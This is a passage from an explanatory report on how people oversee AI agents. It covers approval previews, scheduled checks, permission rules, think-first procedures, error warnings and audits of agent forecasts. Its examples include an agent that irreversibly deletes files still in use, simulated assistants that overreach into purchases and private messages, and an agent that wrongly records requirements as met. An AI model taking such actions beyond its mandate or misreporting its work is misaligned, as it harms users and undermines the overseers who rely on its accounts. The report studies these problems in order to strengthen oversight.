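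People's average confidence in the cases where they missed an error also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The rise was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 1.9.

Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so the display ticked a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. An independent record avoids this problem. The list of assumptions seems more useful, since participants praised it and some in the second study used it to find errors. In the shared drive case, listing the assumption "files nobody has edited are files nobody uses" would show the employee where the agent went wrong, but only if the agent recognised that it was making an assumption.

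Watching an agent live also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative web designs but also narrowed the supervisors' attention and added to their mental load.

### When to ask

An approval screen can help only if it appears at a useful moment. Checking every step of a long job is tedious, but if nobody finds a mistake until the end, people may have to redo much of the work.

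Zhou and colleagues designed a program that schedules checks to save time. For each possible gap between checks, it estimates how long the user will take to confirm the result. It then adds the time needed to find a wrong step and redo the work from there, weighted by how likely an error is. It works backwards from the end of the job to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

Forty-eight people tried scheduled checks with simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks.

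The experiment measured time, not how many harms people caught. The program assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they see it and that the agent can redo the work. A cleanup of the shared drive may meet neither condition, because the nine spreadsheets would look abandoned at every check and the agent can't redo the cleanup once the files are permanently deleted. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The company could also have the agent move files to a holding folder and delete them later, which would make the mistake reversible as long as the folder kept the files for more than a quarter.

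### Rules written in advance

Overseers could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of depending on previews. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

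One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
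|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| An AI reviewer, then the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The participant's rules, then the participant | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After adjustment, it blocked them at a rate 20.1 points lower than people who decided every time, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference from the AI reviewer's group was less certain. The time in the table includes writing the rules, and the time saved compared with deciding every time could be due to chance.

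Participants decided little in advance, because they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided every time. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

Selection could explain part of this difference, since people inclined to refuse may already have chosen "never". But 60% of all overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead, counting those the rules handled automatically, and that is still well above 40%. Having written rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. Some of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended, so they may have differed in other ways.

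The 16 "never" rules worked every time they applied, blocking 31 overreaching actions without an approval prompt. These rules don't depend on how the agent describes its plans. For example, "Never delete a file that any program has read this year", enforced from the access log, would have saved the nine spreadsheets. "Ask before deleting" would have shown the reviewer the line about 412 files and an approve button.

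### Making people think first

Other procedures are designed to get people to form their own view. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick judgment at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. An AI could suggest replacements. Some people had to press a button to see its suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it and could then revise, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

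These steps reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and a company can't count on all its overseers being like that. A 30-second wait on each of 100 permission requests would take 50 minutes of a developer's day.

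The button may be the weakest of the three. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the earlier experiment reported the forcing designs together, so it is hard to tell whether the button helped. In their own experiment, 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person and could ask for an AI's opinion. They did so about a quarter of the time, and were no more accurate than when the opinion always appeared. People tended to ask when they were unsure, and then to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong.

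There is stronger evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A different Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom problems with an AI recommendation for each. Half the recommendations were misleading. One, for example, treated a quiet pupil as disengaged, although the pupil took notes and finished the work. Trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched the experts' choice.

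| Recommendation | Correct after judging first | Correct after seeing the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice copied a misleading recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as trainees who had no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

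Judging first could make people too attached to their own answer to accept good advice. The measured loss was one percentage point, which could be chance. If that figure is right, judging first does more good than harm when more than about 6% of recommendations are bad. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 points, which would raise that threshold to more than 40%. Judging first also requires an extra judgment in every case, including the many in which the advice is good.

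In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge each pair of faces unaided, then showed them the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

| Share of all decisions | Advice always shown | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person saw wrong advice and followed it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person and AI made the same mistake, so no advice appeared | – | 1.9% |
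| Person saw correct advice and rejected it | 5.6% | 4.0% |

People handled the AI's advice better when they saw it only after disagreeing with it, and they also rejected good advice less often. But the procedure accepted any answer that matched the AI's, so nothing prompted people to recheck the mistakes they shared with it. Counting those mistakes, they agreed with the AI's errors more often than people who always saw its advice (2.8% versus 2.1%). Overall accuracy was about 93% with this procedure and 92% when the advice always appeared, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

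The employee and the agent would make the same mistake about the spreadsheets, so the agent's preview would seem to confirm the employee's view. Judging before seeing the preview would help more if the employee started with a question that can't be answered from the dates, such as which reports the finance team produces each quarter.

### Warning people about errors

A brief warning about an AI's error rate may help people catch its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to judge whether images of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten of them, all of the same type. On those ten, students who had read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong made errors 13% of the time. The error rate was 20% for students who had read that 80% of the advice was correct, and 29% for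 students told neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The warnings didn't measurably lower accuracy on images where the AI was right.

In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also cut errors on the misleading images, from about 30% to 17%. But in a third, people who read the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

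These results are better than those for Skitka's "Verify" reminders, or for telling people that an AI was overconfident. The task may explain the difference, because the students had nothing else to monitor and could see that the advice was wrong by looking at the image again. An employee who read "20% of these previews are wrong" would have a reason to check them but might find nothing on the screen to check them against. The company would also need to know the actual error rate.

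### Auditing the forecasts

A company can check an agent's forecasts with a forecast audit, which compares them with what later happened. The company should store each forecast before the overseer decides, in a log that the agent can't edit. Each forecast also has to be specific enough for someone to mark it true or false. "No scheduled job will fail by 31 January because of a missing file" is easier to mark than "no active project affected". On the date given in the forecast, someone checks the result and records it beside the forecast and the overseer's decision.

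The company should score each type of action separately. Suppose 900 cleanups of temporary files do unforeseen harm 1% of the time and 100 cleanups of shared folders do so 10% of the time. The overall rate is 1.9%, which makes the agent look much safer with shared folders than it is.

When a type of task has few results, the estimate of how reliable the agent's forecasts are should also draw on earlier evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to combine new results with earlier evidence when estimating how reliable each step of a job is, and it would also work for forecasts. Suppose the agent's forecasts were right 95% of the time in earlier tests, and the company counts those tests as 20 cleanups, 19 of which matched the forecast. If 24 of the next 30 real cleanups match, the new estimate is 43 out of 50, or 86%. The company has to judge how many cleanups the earlier tests should count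 for.

Auditors also need to check a random sample of actions with clean previews, since nothing on the screen marks the ones that hide a harm. If a share $p$ of clean previews hide a harm, the chance of finding none in 300 random samples is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. So if auditors trace 300 randomly chosen actions and find no harm, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of samples. If the auditors would notice only half of the harms, the limit doubles to 2%.

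In the catch-rate model, auditing 300 clean previews helps distinguish between agents, but finding one harm doesn't show that an agent is bad. The agent that reveals 30% of harms hides one behind about 1.5% of its clean previews, so the audit would find at least one harm about 99% of the time. It would also find at least one about 72% of the time for the agent that reveals 80%.

An audit can also estimate the revealing rate. Suppose 945 of 1,000 previews are clean and auditors find 4 harms in a sample of 300 of them, which suggests about 13 hidden harms among the 945. If 6 of the 55 warnings are justified, the agent reveals about 6 harms in 19, or 32%. But with only four harms in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 64%, so the company couldn't tell whether it is above the 53% at which a preview starts to help.

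At one cleanup a week, collecting 300 samples would take nearly six years, and the company would probably have replaced the agent by then. The method suits frequent actions, or a group of companies that use the same agent and pool their results. It tests only the agent's forecasts, not how well overseers respond to them. To measure that, the company could plant false previews in a test environment, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

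### Refused actions and rare disasters

A refused action has no result to compare with its forecast, and leaving refusals out makes the agent look better than it is. In the catch-rate model, the weaker agent's clean previews miss 14 harms, and the overseer catches about 3 of them. The rate of harm is therefore 1.2% among the clean previews the overseer approves, compared with 1.5% among all clean previews. A more careful overseer would make the same agent look even safer. The problem is worse for warnings, because overseers refuse most of the actions that carry one. Auditors can reduce the problem in both cases by choosing their sample before the overseer decides and running the refused actions on a copy of the drive.

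Audits can also miss rare, severe harms because a random sample is unlikely to include them. Suppose one cleanup in 10,000 destroys records that the company can't replace. A random sample of 300 would include such a case only about 3% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 harmless results to show that the rate was below one in 10,000. Suppose also that each harmless cleanup gains the company 1 unit of value and each disaster loses it 100,000. Disasters would then lose the company an average of 10 units per cleanup, about ten times what the agent gains, and the agent could still pass its audit.

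Auditors can examine every action of a type they know to be dangerous, such as deletions with no backup, and can count near misses, such as a file that someone restored just in time. Neither method helps with a danger nobody has thought of. A backup helps even with those dangers, as long as the company keeps it until someone notices the loss. For the nine spreadsheets, the company would have to keep it until the finance report next runs.
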